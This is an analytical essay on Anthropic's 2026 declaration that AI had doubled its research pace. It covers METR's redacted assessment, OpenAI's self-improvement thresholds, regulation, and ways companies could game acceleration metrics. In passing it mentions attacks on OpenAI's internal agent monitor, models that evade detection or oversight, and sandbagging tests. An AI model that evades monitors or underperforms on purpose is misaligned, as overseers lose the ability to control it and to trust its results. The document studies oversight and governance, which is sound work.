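| October 26 | Anthropic might not identify one until afterwards | No warning that the company was about to meet it |
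| November 2 | Anthropic had in the past not identified one until afterwards | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| November 10 | The same admission | The company has met it, on the basis of expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the last version, Anthropic also dropped the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold." Judging by the previous day's system card, the sentence was still true of its newest released model. Without it, investors had no statement on whether Anthropic had designated any model that it uses internally and has not released. But the company's stated grounds for declaring the threshold met suggest that it was not relying on those models either.

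Anthropic gave nearly the same grounds for its two November statements. On November 2, it cited internal estimates and expectations for future models, and on November 10 it cited expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In those eight days, its conclusion changed from "may imminently meet" to "have met". METR published its two reports between the statements. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who applies the policy as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, publicly agreed with much of METR's assessment. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. METR's reports may have influenced Anthropic's determination, but the dates alone don't prove it.

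Another possible reason is that the November 2 wording was consistent only while Anthropic was unsure. The threshold applies if Anthropic does "observe or expect" a doubling, so on a plain reading, a company that expects a doubling soon has already met it. The November 2 statement avoided this contradiction by saying "may". Once Anthropic was confident enough to remove that word, it could no longer say "imminently" and had to say it had met the threshold.

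By basing its determination on future models, Anthropic decided, at least for this case, that models that do not exist yet can count. Its policy had left that question open. "Expect" could also be read more narrowly, as covering only the present. On that reading, a company might believe that its research is already going twice as fast but have to wait for finished models to confirm it.

Anthropic has not settled how far ahead it may look when judging whether the threshold is met. It needs some limit, because many people at AI companies have thought for years that AI would eventually double the pace of research. Without a limit, a company that shared that view in 2024 would have met the threshold then. Anthropic evidently had a limit in mind, since it did not declare the threshold met until November, but investors can't tell whether it was three months or two years.

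Anthropic gave METR forecasts of future models' metrics, and Zinner notes that METR lists these among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. So at least one outside group knew something about the expectations involved, though METR's published findings cover acceleration up to October and do not endorse the determination.

Anthropic announced that it had met its safety threshold in a share prospectus, which is an odd place for such a statement. On November 12, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. American law makes companies liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus, which may be why the firmest wording appeared there first. The cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

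### The newest model and the company's pace

Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while only organizations that Anthropic approves can use Mythos. In testing before release, the model helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that the company called "otherwise-infeasible".

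In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the first is about the model and the second is about the company.

On the replacement route, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was not close to able to do the work of all its researchers. The pace route concerns how quickly one model follows another, which is not a property of any single model. On that route, the most sensible reading of "Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold" is that the pace of progress up to and including Mythos 5.2 has not clearly doubled. Anthropic can believe this and still expect the pace to double with the next models.

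For example, using the formula from the first section, suppose the current model could speed up research by 2.2 times and the company gets three quarters of the possible gain. Realized acceleration is 1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.9, which is below the threshold. The company expects its next model to have a potential acceleration of 3, which at the same adoption would give a realized acceleration of 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. The company would then be correct to write in the current model's card that the threshold had not been met, and also correct to say that it expected to double the pace.

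The safeguards that the policy attaches to the threshold apply to the company's research as a whole, so the "no" for Mythos 5.2 did not exempt that model from anything. It had more effect on what people understood. Customers who read the card on November 9 learned that the model was below the threshold and that Anthropic would "publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration", while investors who read the prospectus a day later learned that the company was past it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, put the part of the card on automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy threat model 2" is Anthropic's label for the danger from automated research.

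"Gaslit" is a harsh word for a finding that Anthropic marked as uncertain, but Anthropic already knew on November 2 that it might be about to meet the threshold. One sentence in the card about the company's overall pace would have prevented most of the confusion. Cards that cover one model at a time work for dangers that depend on what a model can do, but they work badly when the threshold can be met through the company's overall pace.

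### Cotra's argument that the company had already crossed

On November 6, four days before the determination, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, and had not taken part in the assessment of Anthropic or seen the unredacted report.

Cotra reads the policy as having two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. METR found that the pace had doubled by October, with AI as the main cause, which appears to satisfy both conditions. If METR is right, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold before it filed anything about its expectations.

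This argument is attractive because it needs no forecast. The researchers who leaned against the view that the threshold had been crossed do not contradict it, because they were judging the models of July 15, while Cotra was writing about the pace in October.

There are several replies, and they differ a lot in strength.

The weakest objection is that 1.9 is less than 2. Anthropic's policy has no margin for error, and METR thought the 1.9 estimate could easily be 1.3 or 3. That range is too wide to settle whether the company is above or below 2, so it would be as wrong to answer a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

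A better reply is about the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, a period when Anthropic's progress was sometimes relatively slow. The policy compares it with the fastest extended stretch Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If that stretch ran 15% above the average, a speedup of 1.9 falls to about 1.65. Cotra's summary includes the fastest sustained rate, but METR's published ratio isn't obviously measured against it.

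The policy also compares the pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, which can make the threshold even harder to meet. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the extra speed, as METR estimated, other factors alone would have brought the company to 1.2 times the old pace. The actual pace would then be only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI.

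Anthropic may not intend so strict a comparison. It separately requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and it would hardly need that condition if the comparison already removed everything AI did not cause. The condition makes more sense if the baseline is simply the old trend. On this looser reading, Cotra's case is much stronger, because 80% is clearly a substantial part.

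Another objection is that METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, while the policy is about AI's capabilities in aggregate. If progress on vaguer, longer work has sped up less, then aggregate progress has sped up less than METR's finding suggests. This objection is hard to test because nobody has a good index of such work. Taken too far, it would mean that no available evidence could show the threshold had been crossed.

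The policy also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, a condition missing from Cotra's two-part summary. This matters because nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's speedup came from a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. Such a gain could double the pace for a while and then run out.

Cotra acknowledges that further acceleration isn't automatic, because ideas get harder to find and AI has to help each researcher more and more just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra expects better models to provide that extra help, and concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration supports Cotra's expectation, but the one-year timeline depends on the extrapolation holding.

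The public evidence does not show that Anthropic had observed a doubling by its own definition. Cotra's conclusion is much better supported if it rests on the word "expect". A company whose pace is already near 1.9 times the baseline, whose models are improving and whose researchers see no obvious bottleneck ought to expect to pass 2. An expected pace of 2.7 or more would satisfy even the strict comparison with progress without AI. Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later. Because it relied on expectations, it did not have to decide whether its past progress had been 1.7, 1.9 or 2 times the baseline.

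Anthropic based its determination on forecasts, which makes it harder to check than an observed doubling. METR could examine the existing scores behind an observed doubling, and Anthropic could one day publish them. By relying on forecasts, Anthropic left open whether the doubling had already happened, and it added in the same filing that "we continue to assess the underlying data".

### What the determination required

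Meeting the threshold brought in a set of plans, some of which were well under way by November 10. It did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow its research.

The most distinctive measure is the plan to log all critical AI-development work, a state the policy calls "eyes on everything". AI systems are to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Anthropic's August risk report had already described automated monitoring of internal use, including monitoring during training and testing, and had a section on its important limitations. Logging all critical work is much harder than archiving selected activity.

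Anthropic also plans to assess systematically whether its models behave as intended, using interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). The two methods complement each other because interpretability may reveal problems even when a model recognizes a test and behaves well throughout it.

Anthropic finished one of the planned measures, the system for finding ways around the biological-weapons safeguards, on October 6, before the determination. To check the system, the company compared its results with those of the bug bounties it ran between April 20 and September 11. The system helps protect against outsiders misusing a model to make weapons, but it does little to help if a company can no longer follow its own research.

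The security work had only reached the prototype stage. The remaining plan was to produce risk reports and have an outside expert review them. This was already happening in some form, since METR had reviewed the research sections of two such reports.

Anthropic does not promise to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry unilaterally. So even after the determination, it had not promised the level of protection it thinks a model at this threshold needs.

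Declaring the threshold met therefore required little of Anthropic. A company loses little by acting on an uncertain forecast when a false alarm means only extra logging and reports. For the same reason, the case is weak evidence that expectations would work as a trigger for more burdensome measures. Anthropic might have waited for much firmer evidence if the threshold had required it to halt training in the weeks before its share sale.

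### After November 10

In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports would follow.

The next large step came on November 30, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei announced the pause in the same essay as the training delay and the 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research.

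None of these steps is among the measures the policy lists for the research threshold, so Anthropic went further than the determination required. Pausing public releases protects people outside the company from misuse, but the pause alone does not slow acceleration, because an unreleased model can still work on its successor. The training delay and the 14-day wait do affect the pace of research, although both are short.

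On December 4, Anthropic also published its pretraining-loss curve, which may be part of what it had promised to publish about overall trends. The curve gives outsiders another record of past progress, but Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models, which the curve can't show.

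## Can outsiders check whether a threshold has been crossed?

Outsiders can test a public model's potential to speed up research, but they need the company's records to check whether its research has sped up, and its forecasts to check whether it will. The closest outside look so far is METR's work at Anthropic in 2026. METR concluded that the company's pace had roughly doubled, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of the conclusion.

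### What an outsider needs

To estimate potential acceleration, an outsider needs the model, good tools, a lot of computing power and enough time to use them well. Anyone can buy access to a public model and run research tasks on it, and other groups can repeat the tests and dispute the results. These tests can show that a model is good enough to cross a threshold, but rarely that it isn't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and outsiders with small budgets have even more reason to treat their results that way.

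Outsiders also can't buy access to an unreleased model. A company's newest model, which is the most likely to have crossed a threshold, may work on the company's research for months before anyone outside can test it.

To check realized acceleration, an outsider needs much more than access to a model. They need benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when staff could first use them, because public releases may lag behind internal use. To estimate how much of a speedup came from AI, they also need to know how fast the company's computing power and staff have grown and how its researchers use models. The company holds all these records, and an evaluator may not be able to tell whether they are complete.

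To check expected acceleration, an outside evaluator needs the company's forecasts. The evaluator can judge how reliable they are by comparing earlier forecasts with the actual results. Suppose a company's last four models each scored about 2.5 points higher than it had predicted, on an index that normally rises 15 points a year. Each model was about two months ahead of its forecast, so the evaluator would have good reason to think the next forecast is too low. This works only if the company wrote down its forecasts before it knew the scores.

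### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected and had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

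Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. The table compares what METR received with what reached the public.

| Evidence | What METR got | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Scores for released and unreleased models | A graph of the scores, and METR's estimate of the speedup |
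| Training compute | Figures for each domain | The conclusion that faster growth did not cause the speedup |
| Progress in methods | Metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning | No key intermediate measures or estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Bottlenecks | Data and interviews | The conclusion that none was obvious, without the details |
| Expected progress | Forecasts of a future model's metrics | No forecasts |
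| Use of computing power for capabilities and for safety | No finding, because Anthropic dropped the check | Only that Anthropic had dropped it |
| Unreleased models | No hands-on access, which METR did not request | No outside tests of these models in the assessment |

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The split could help explain what caused a speedup. If a company raises the share of its research chips that go to capabilities from 60% to 80%, capabilities research gets a third more computing power without the company buying any more chips. METR may have been able to account for this from its other data, but readers can't tell. The split would also show whether a company was keeping up its safety work as its models improved.

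The lack of hands-on access matters less for assessing realized acceleration, since Anthropic already had scores for the models. But without that access, METR could not try its own tools on the newest models, so the assessment is a weaker guide to their potential. METR did separately evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

### The case for the redactions

METR reports that Anthropic made the redactions to keep its secrets from speeding up rival developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

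The competitive reason for secrecy is strongest for the bottlenecks and weaker for an overall estimate of algorithmic progress. A rival that learned what was holding Anthropic back, and how it was getting around the problem, would know where to spend its own money. Learning that a competitor's methods improve, for example, fourfold a year may encourage a rival to try harder, but the rival still wouldn't know what to try. Anthropic could probably have published more figures of this kind without helping its rivals much.

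Still, outsiders have trouble drawing the line. METR said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Mowshowitz thinks the published argument from benchmarks is only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and that the redacted part is stronger. That fits METR's statement about which evidence it found most informative. But METR also saw several plausible interpretations of much of that evidence, so the evidence might not settle the question.

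If a government body or another evaluator read the unredacted report and reached the same conclusion, the public would no longer depend on one group's judgment, and rivals would learn nothing new. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should want to see the full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. But each additional holder of the secrets gives thieves another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information.

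### How independent the evaluator is

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators who have expertise in how tests of advanced models can go wrong, hold no shares in the company, and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

METR largely meets this standard financially. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

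Access is a harder problem. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work depends on that company even if it takes no money from it. METR published its criticism anyway, which is good evidence of its independence, but a group with less funding or a weaker reputation might not have done so.

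### The lighter review in October

Two weeks before the acceleration assessment came out, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's account of the danger of its models pursuing their own goals. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part.

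Anthropic used neither power. The reviewers made small changes after its feedback but did not change any conclusion. In November, Anthropic had less formal control over a much deeper assessment but removed far more material, probably because an assessment based on eleven weeks with internal data contains many more secrets than a review of a finished report. So when evaluators have more access, the public may be able to check less of their evidence.

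A review of a finished report can also miss what the company left out. METR faced no specific redactions when it assessed Anthropic's February risk report, but the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was justified in leaving that evidence out.

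On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six members have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

Both changes are improvements. An evaluator inside the company can look at records directly and notice what is missing from a selection someone else prepared. But Anthropic did not veto METR's November conclusions either. The removal of evidence limited what the public could check, so the value of the new terms will depend on how much evidence METR can publish with its conclusions.

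### OpenAI's self-improvement category

OpenAI asked outside groups to test GPT-5.5 for several dangers, but self-improvement was the only category it tracks for which the model's system card listed no outside evaluator, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The nonprofit SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked at biology. The security company Irregular, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute looked at cyberattacks, and Apollo Research checked for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests).

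OpenAI's researchers know best how much a model helps with their work, but their estimates may still be unreliable. Anthropic's staff know their own work best too, and METR found good reasons to question their estimates. OpenAI's staff also work for a company that would have to halt development if they found that a model had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI has let METR test other models, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 (METR, 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. Tests like these can help show whether OpenAI is nearing its leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, but not whether it has met the lagging indicator, which depends on how long each generation of models takes to produce. To check that, an outsider would need internal records like those METR saw at Anthropic.

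In another project, which METR published in October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. This test of a safeguard matters for oversight, but it doesn't measure acceleration.

The LessWrong post proposes that independent bodies decide whether a company has crossed a threshold. This would remove the conflict of interest but not the uncertainty. METR's estimate for Anthropic remained very uncertain even after eleven weeks of work there. An independent body would still need a rule for uncertain cases, and it could hardly do better than METR if it had less access.

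The post also criticizes a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. Outsiders can easily check whether OpenAI announced the change, but the risk judgment depends on OpenAI's own assessment.

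### What law and voluntary agreements require

Neither California's Senate Bill 53 nor the European Union's code of practice requires a company to report how much AI has sped up its research. The White House accord might lead to such a requirement, depending on standards that are not due until January 2027.

As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally and to send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. It does not require them to hire an auditor, but they must disclose how they use outside evaluators.

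California's SB 53 could cover acceleration if a company included it in the framework that the law requires. OpenAI has done so only in part. It uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirement, but the test for a fivefold speedup is in its separate *Preparedness Framework*, which includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI could therefore probably ignore that test without breaching its duty under SB 53 to follow its published framework, although doing so might cause it other legal trouble.

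In the legal document, OpenAI defines severe harm as, for example, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Doubling the pace of research is not an incident, even if it makes several kinds of incident more likely. The document covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases internally", the risk of models getting around oversight. It might not cover a model that OpenAI kept for its own research and that stayed within the company's controls.

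OpenAI lists self-improvement there as a possible source of loss of control, but it ranks models by how independently they work, how well they deceive and whether they take unauthorized action, not by how fast research is going. A model in the middle tier has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex work and can reliably evade detection. An obedient model that tripled the pace of research would not clearly belong in that tier.

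The EU code has a similar gap. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which mainly covers models placed on the European market. The code asks companies to let independent evaluators test their most powerful models, with some exceptions. OpenAI's document is also the public summary of the safety framework the company keeps under the code, so the public doesn't see everything OpenAI has written for regulators.

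The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence makes the strongest commitment to outside audits. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed it in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start before they know what standard to check against.

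These auditors could examine research acceleration, since they will already be inside the companies. But an auditor that checks only whether a company follows its own procedures might report no problems while the company's research pace doubles. To prevent this, the standards would have to require companies to measure their research pace and give the auditor the data.

### Metrics that companies could report

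In March 2025, METR advised the US government to measure how far the leading AI developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI. It also suggested that the government prepare rules requiring companies to report very large training runs and deployments and to submit their safety plans to outside oversight.

Anthropic now publishes the share of its research and development that Claude leads, which is close to the first of these measures. The table lists it with other measures that METR or the companies have proposed or used, along with how each would help an outsider and its main weakness.

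| Measure | What it helps to estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | Adoption | The company decides what counts as "led" |
| Code merged per person | Early signs of acceleration | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs | How fast methods improve, and why | Companies consider it highly confidential |
| Pretraining loss | Progress before a model is finished | Companies use different test data, so their figures can't be compared |
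| Scores of unreleased models, with dates of internal use | Realized acceleration | Reveals models the company has not announced |

Companies will be tempted to manipulate any measure that could trigger burdensome safeguards. Anthropic notes that it does not reward staff for the number of lines of code they write, which gives them less reason to inflate that figure. But a company that wants to stay below a threshold has a reason to keep its figures low. It could, for example, make a person approve each step that a model already takes correctly, then count the work as collaborative instead of AI-led. An outsider would need the company's definitions, and ideally a sample of the underlying records, to notice this.

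The last row would probably be the most useful to outsiders for the burden it puts on a company. A company could publish the date when most staff first got access to each model, which is the date METR used, without revealing how it built the models. Anthropic has done this once, in a graph of code output that marks staff access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release.

METR has also proposed periodically assessing whole companies instead of single models and combining the results into a public assessment of the industry. This suits pace thresholds, and it would also show whether the companies are speeding up together. METR planned to begin with model tests, extrapolation, evidence of real-world effects and information requested from companies, so the quality of the assessments would still depend partly on the companies' cooperation.

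Voluntary reporting has already done some good. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a sceptic of the periodic risk reports describes being won over by how much Anthropic voluntarily disclosed, some of it alarming. That praise assumes that Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst, which only someone with access to its internal records can check.

### What released models show

The public can get a rough idea of a company's pace without special access. Published figures sometimes support a stronger conclusion than the company draws from them. For example, Kwa's estimate of how much more each researcher gets done rests mainly on one figure Anthropic published about code. Revenue is another public signal, but Todd notes that competition from open models tends to push prices below what the models are worth to customers. Revenue could therefore grow more slowly than the models' usefulness.

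Benchmark scores of released models are the most direct public evidence. The gap between a public model and its unreleased counterpart can be small. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models on METR's graph had the same dates as public ones, and guessed that each pair came from the same pretraining run. The scores differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace, which is too little to change anyone's view of the trend. The problem is larger when a company doesn't release a strong model at all.

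Outsiders can also misread the pace of progress if the delay between staff access and public release changes. If a company always releases its models three months after staff get them, the public sees the correct pace three months late. But if the delay grows from one month to four over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in those twelve months, and a true pace of twice the baseline looks like 1.5 times.

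This could now happen at Anthropic, because it has paused general release of new advanced models. During the pause, the public record will tend to flatten even if the company's research keeps speeding up. When releases resume, the record will overstate the pace instead. If the delay in the example shrinks from four months back to one over three months, the public will see six months of the company's progress in that time, and a company moving at twice the baseline pace will appear to be moving at four times the baseline.

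## Can one rule combine the two triggers?

A company can combine the triggers by using each for the safeguards that suit it, requiring security when a model could greatly speed up research and monitoring when the company uses its models heavily. Merging them into a single yes-or-no rule works less well, because such a rule either raises needless alarms or leaves a capable but idle model unprotected.

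### How each trigger goes wrong

A trigger on potential acceleration can fire for a model that nobody will use for research. Suppose a model could double the pace of research only if it ran on half of a company's chips, which the company needs for its customers. If the framework calls for a halt in development, the company must stop its work over a speedup that was not going to happen. The trigger can also fail to fire when tests miss an ability because the testers had weaker tools or fewer chips than later users will have.

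A trigger on realized acceleration can easily fire a year late, and a company can avoid it altogether by using the model less, choosing a baseline that makes the speedup look smaller, or crediting the speedup to something other than AI.

The baseline is probably the easiest of these to manipulate. Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points in one year and by 19, 24, 30 and 38 in the next four. Progress in the last year is about 2.5 times as fast as in the first, but it is never more than 1.27 times as fast as in the year before. A company that resets its baseline every year would never record a doubling.

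Anthropic rules out this version, because its baseline must come from a period without significant help from AI. But Anthropic decides when that help became significant. In August, it was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speedup in 2025. If the faster pace had lasted for three generations of models before AI began to matter, Anthropic could have argued that this period belonged in the baseline. The threshold would then have required nearly four times the old pace. The policy's wording allows this reading, though Anthropic evidently didn't adopt it, since it declared the threshold met in November. A company could prevent this reading by publishing its baseline as a number, with dates, before it trains the models to be compared with that baseline.

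Disputes over causes matter less if the policy sets a low standard of proof. METR thought AI had probably driven much of Anthropic's speedup, but EconoTimes reports that METR cited no decisive evidence. If the threshold had required proof of the cause, Anthropic could have said it had not been met for as long as its researchers disagreed. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

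### When slow adoption is evasion

A company that uses its model sparingly may be evading a threshold, making the world safer, or both. If a model has P = 6 and the company holds adoption at 0.15, realized acceleration is 1 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.75, so a threshold set at a doubling doesn't apply. But the company has also given up most of the speedup, and governments have far more time than they would at an acceleration of 6. If the worry is lost time, this is the result a safeguard should produce.

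Low use does not protect a model from theft, so a company that cites low use to justify weaker security is evading the threshold, whatever its motives.

It can also allow a rapid jump in pace. If the company in the example lifted all its limits, the pace could go from 1.75 towards 6 within months, with no monitoring in place because the monitoring threshold had never applied. The company could also move the research to a slightly weaker model from the same training run and report only how little it uses the stronger one.

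Slow adoption reduces the danger if the company has promised to limit its use of AI in research until the safeguards are ready, access controls enforce that limit, and outsiders can check it. Low realized acceleration is much less reassuring when the company could raise it at any time.

### Four cases under four rules

Realized acceleration can't exceed potential acceleration. If a company measured both perfectly, requiring either trigger would therefore always give the same answer as using potential acceleration alone, and requiring both would give the same answer as using realized acceleration alone. Combining the triggers makes a difference only because the measurements are poor.

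The table applies four rules to four companies, with a doubling as the threshold throughout. It assumes that the measurements are right.

| Case | Either trigger suffices | Both are required | Potential calls for security, use calls for monitoring | A forecast suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, wide use (P = 3, a = 0.8, R = 2.6) | All safeguards | All safeguards | Security and monitoring | All safeguards |
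| Strong model, little use (P = 3, a = 0.1, R = 1.2) | All safeguards | None | Security | All safeguards if the company expects adoption to reach 0.5, otherwise none |
| Weak model, wide use (P = 1.4, a = 0.9, R = 1.36) | None | None | Monitoring | None, unless the company expects a model with P above about 2.1 |
| Weak model, little use (P = 1.4, a = 0.1, R = 1.04) | None | None | None | None, unless the company expects a much stronger model and much wider use |

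The "either suffices" rule tends to produce false alarms. In the second row, the company has to monitor agents that it hardly runs, and if the safeguard is a halt, the company stops for no good reason. The "both are required" rule has the opposite problem in the same row, because a model that could triple a thief's research pace gets only ordinary security. It also never triggers until the slower of the two signals arrives.

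Measurement errors widen the difference between the two rules. In a hypothetical example, tests miss 30% of strong models, and reviews of the company's pace miss 40% of real doublings. For a strong model in wide use, if the two errors are independent, the "either" rule misses 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of cases and the "both" rule misses 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. If each signal also raises a false alarm for 10% of weak models, "either" does so for 19% and "both" for 1%. The example illustrates why "either" suits low-burden safeguards such as logging. Missing 58% of cases would probably be unacceptable for any safeguard against theft.

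The errors are probably not independent, though. A company with poor scaffolds gets low test scores, and its staff also get little help from the model, so both signals can miss the same ability. In the worst case, the "either" rule still misses 30%, so the second signal adds nothing. The company would do better to let outsiders with different tools test the model.

Splitting the safeguards gives the most sensible answer in all four rows. Monitoring a weak model in wide use may look like a false alarm, but a weak model with broad permissions can still do damage, and people can lose track of its work. The split rule has two weaknesses:

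- If tests miss an ability, the weights stay underprotected however much the company uses the model. An observed doubling should therefore turn on security as well, since it proves that the potential was there.
- Neither safeguard slows anything down, so the rule gives society no extra time. That needs a separate limit on pace.

A forecast is the only one of the four options that can trigger safeguards before the danger exists, but it is also the easiest to get wrong without anyone noticing. A company that expected, even sincerely, to keep its use low forever would never have to protect a strong model under this rule.

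### How the companies' designs compare

OpenAI joins its two indicators for Critical self-improvement with "or", so meeting either one is enough. That helps only if one of them can be met early, and neither can. The superhuman research agent comes late and has no agreed test, and the fivefold speedup comes later still. OpenAI may have set both indicators so high because it attaches a halt in development to this level and wants to avoid stopping work by mistake.

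At the High level, OpenAI is closer to the split rule, since a model with enough potential triggers stronger security, but the part about use is missing. A model at High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale, while the equivalent entry for self-improvement lists only security controls. A model that reached High in self-improvement alone could therefore do most of OpenAI's research without triggering the requirement for misalignment safeguards. OpenAI does list a report on these safeguards as a potential response if such a model can also work for long stretches without direction, and it monitors its agents anyway. Still, it could easily extend the cybersecurity rule to self-improvement.

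Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording allows a forecast in place of an observation. The pace route then uses "and" to add two conditions, that automation was a substantial cause and that there will be further acceleration. Suppose Anthropic put the chance of a doubling at 80%, of automation being a substantial cause at 90%, and of further acceleration at 60%. If these were independent, the chance of all three would be about 43%. Anthropic could then think each condition more likely than not, but also think the situation the threshold describes probably would not arise.

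The determination of November 10 was about the company, but another of Anthropic's rules applies to individual models. It requires a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that it concludes has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic's newest model had not crossed it, according to the system card from the day before the determination. Read literally, the rules allow the company to be past its threshold without having a highly capable model. This probably makes little practical difference, because Anthropic also plans outside review of risk reports at the threshold. It would matter to a company that copied only one of the rules.

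Anthropic's rule for reporting on internal models depends partly on use, since it automatically covers any model the company deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research." The rule can take effect before a threshold does, and it requires only a report, so a false alarm does little harm.

But "fully autonomous" is a strict condition. Claude did none of Anthropic's measured work in August with full autonomy, so the automatic part of the rule would apparently have covered none of the company's 30,000 agents. A company could avoid it indefinitely by having people approve a few steps. A better rule would count agent-hours, or the share of research that AI leads, and would set the threshold well below full autonomy.

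Reporting can also be slow. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the information in each report can be up to 30 days old at publication. If Anthropic put a model to work just after one report's cut-off date, the model might not appear in a report for about seven months. A separate rule shortens this delay by requiring an analysis within 30 days after Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but Anthropic has no deadline for making that determination.

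### Holding back use

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a measure that doesn't require estimating potential or realized acceleration. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on improving future models. The 14 days begin when the training run ends, which a company can date to the day. This avoids saturated tests, arguments about baselines and months of waiting for a trend.

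Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier and when a model it keeps updating has finished training, and both decisions are open to dispute. Research on running models more efficiently may not count as improving their capabilities, but it frees chips for work that does. Amodei proposed that a law impose a similar wait on any model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. A developer that improved its model in many small steps might never have to wait.

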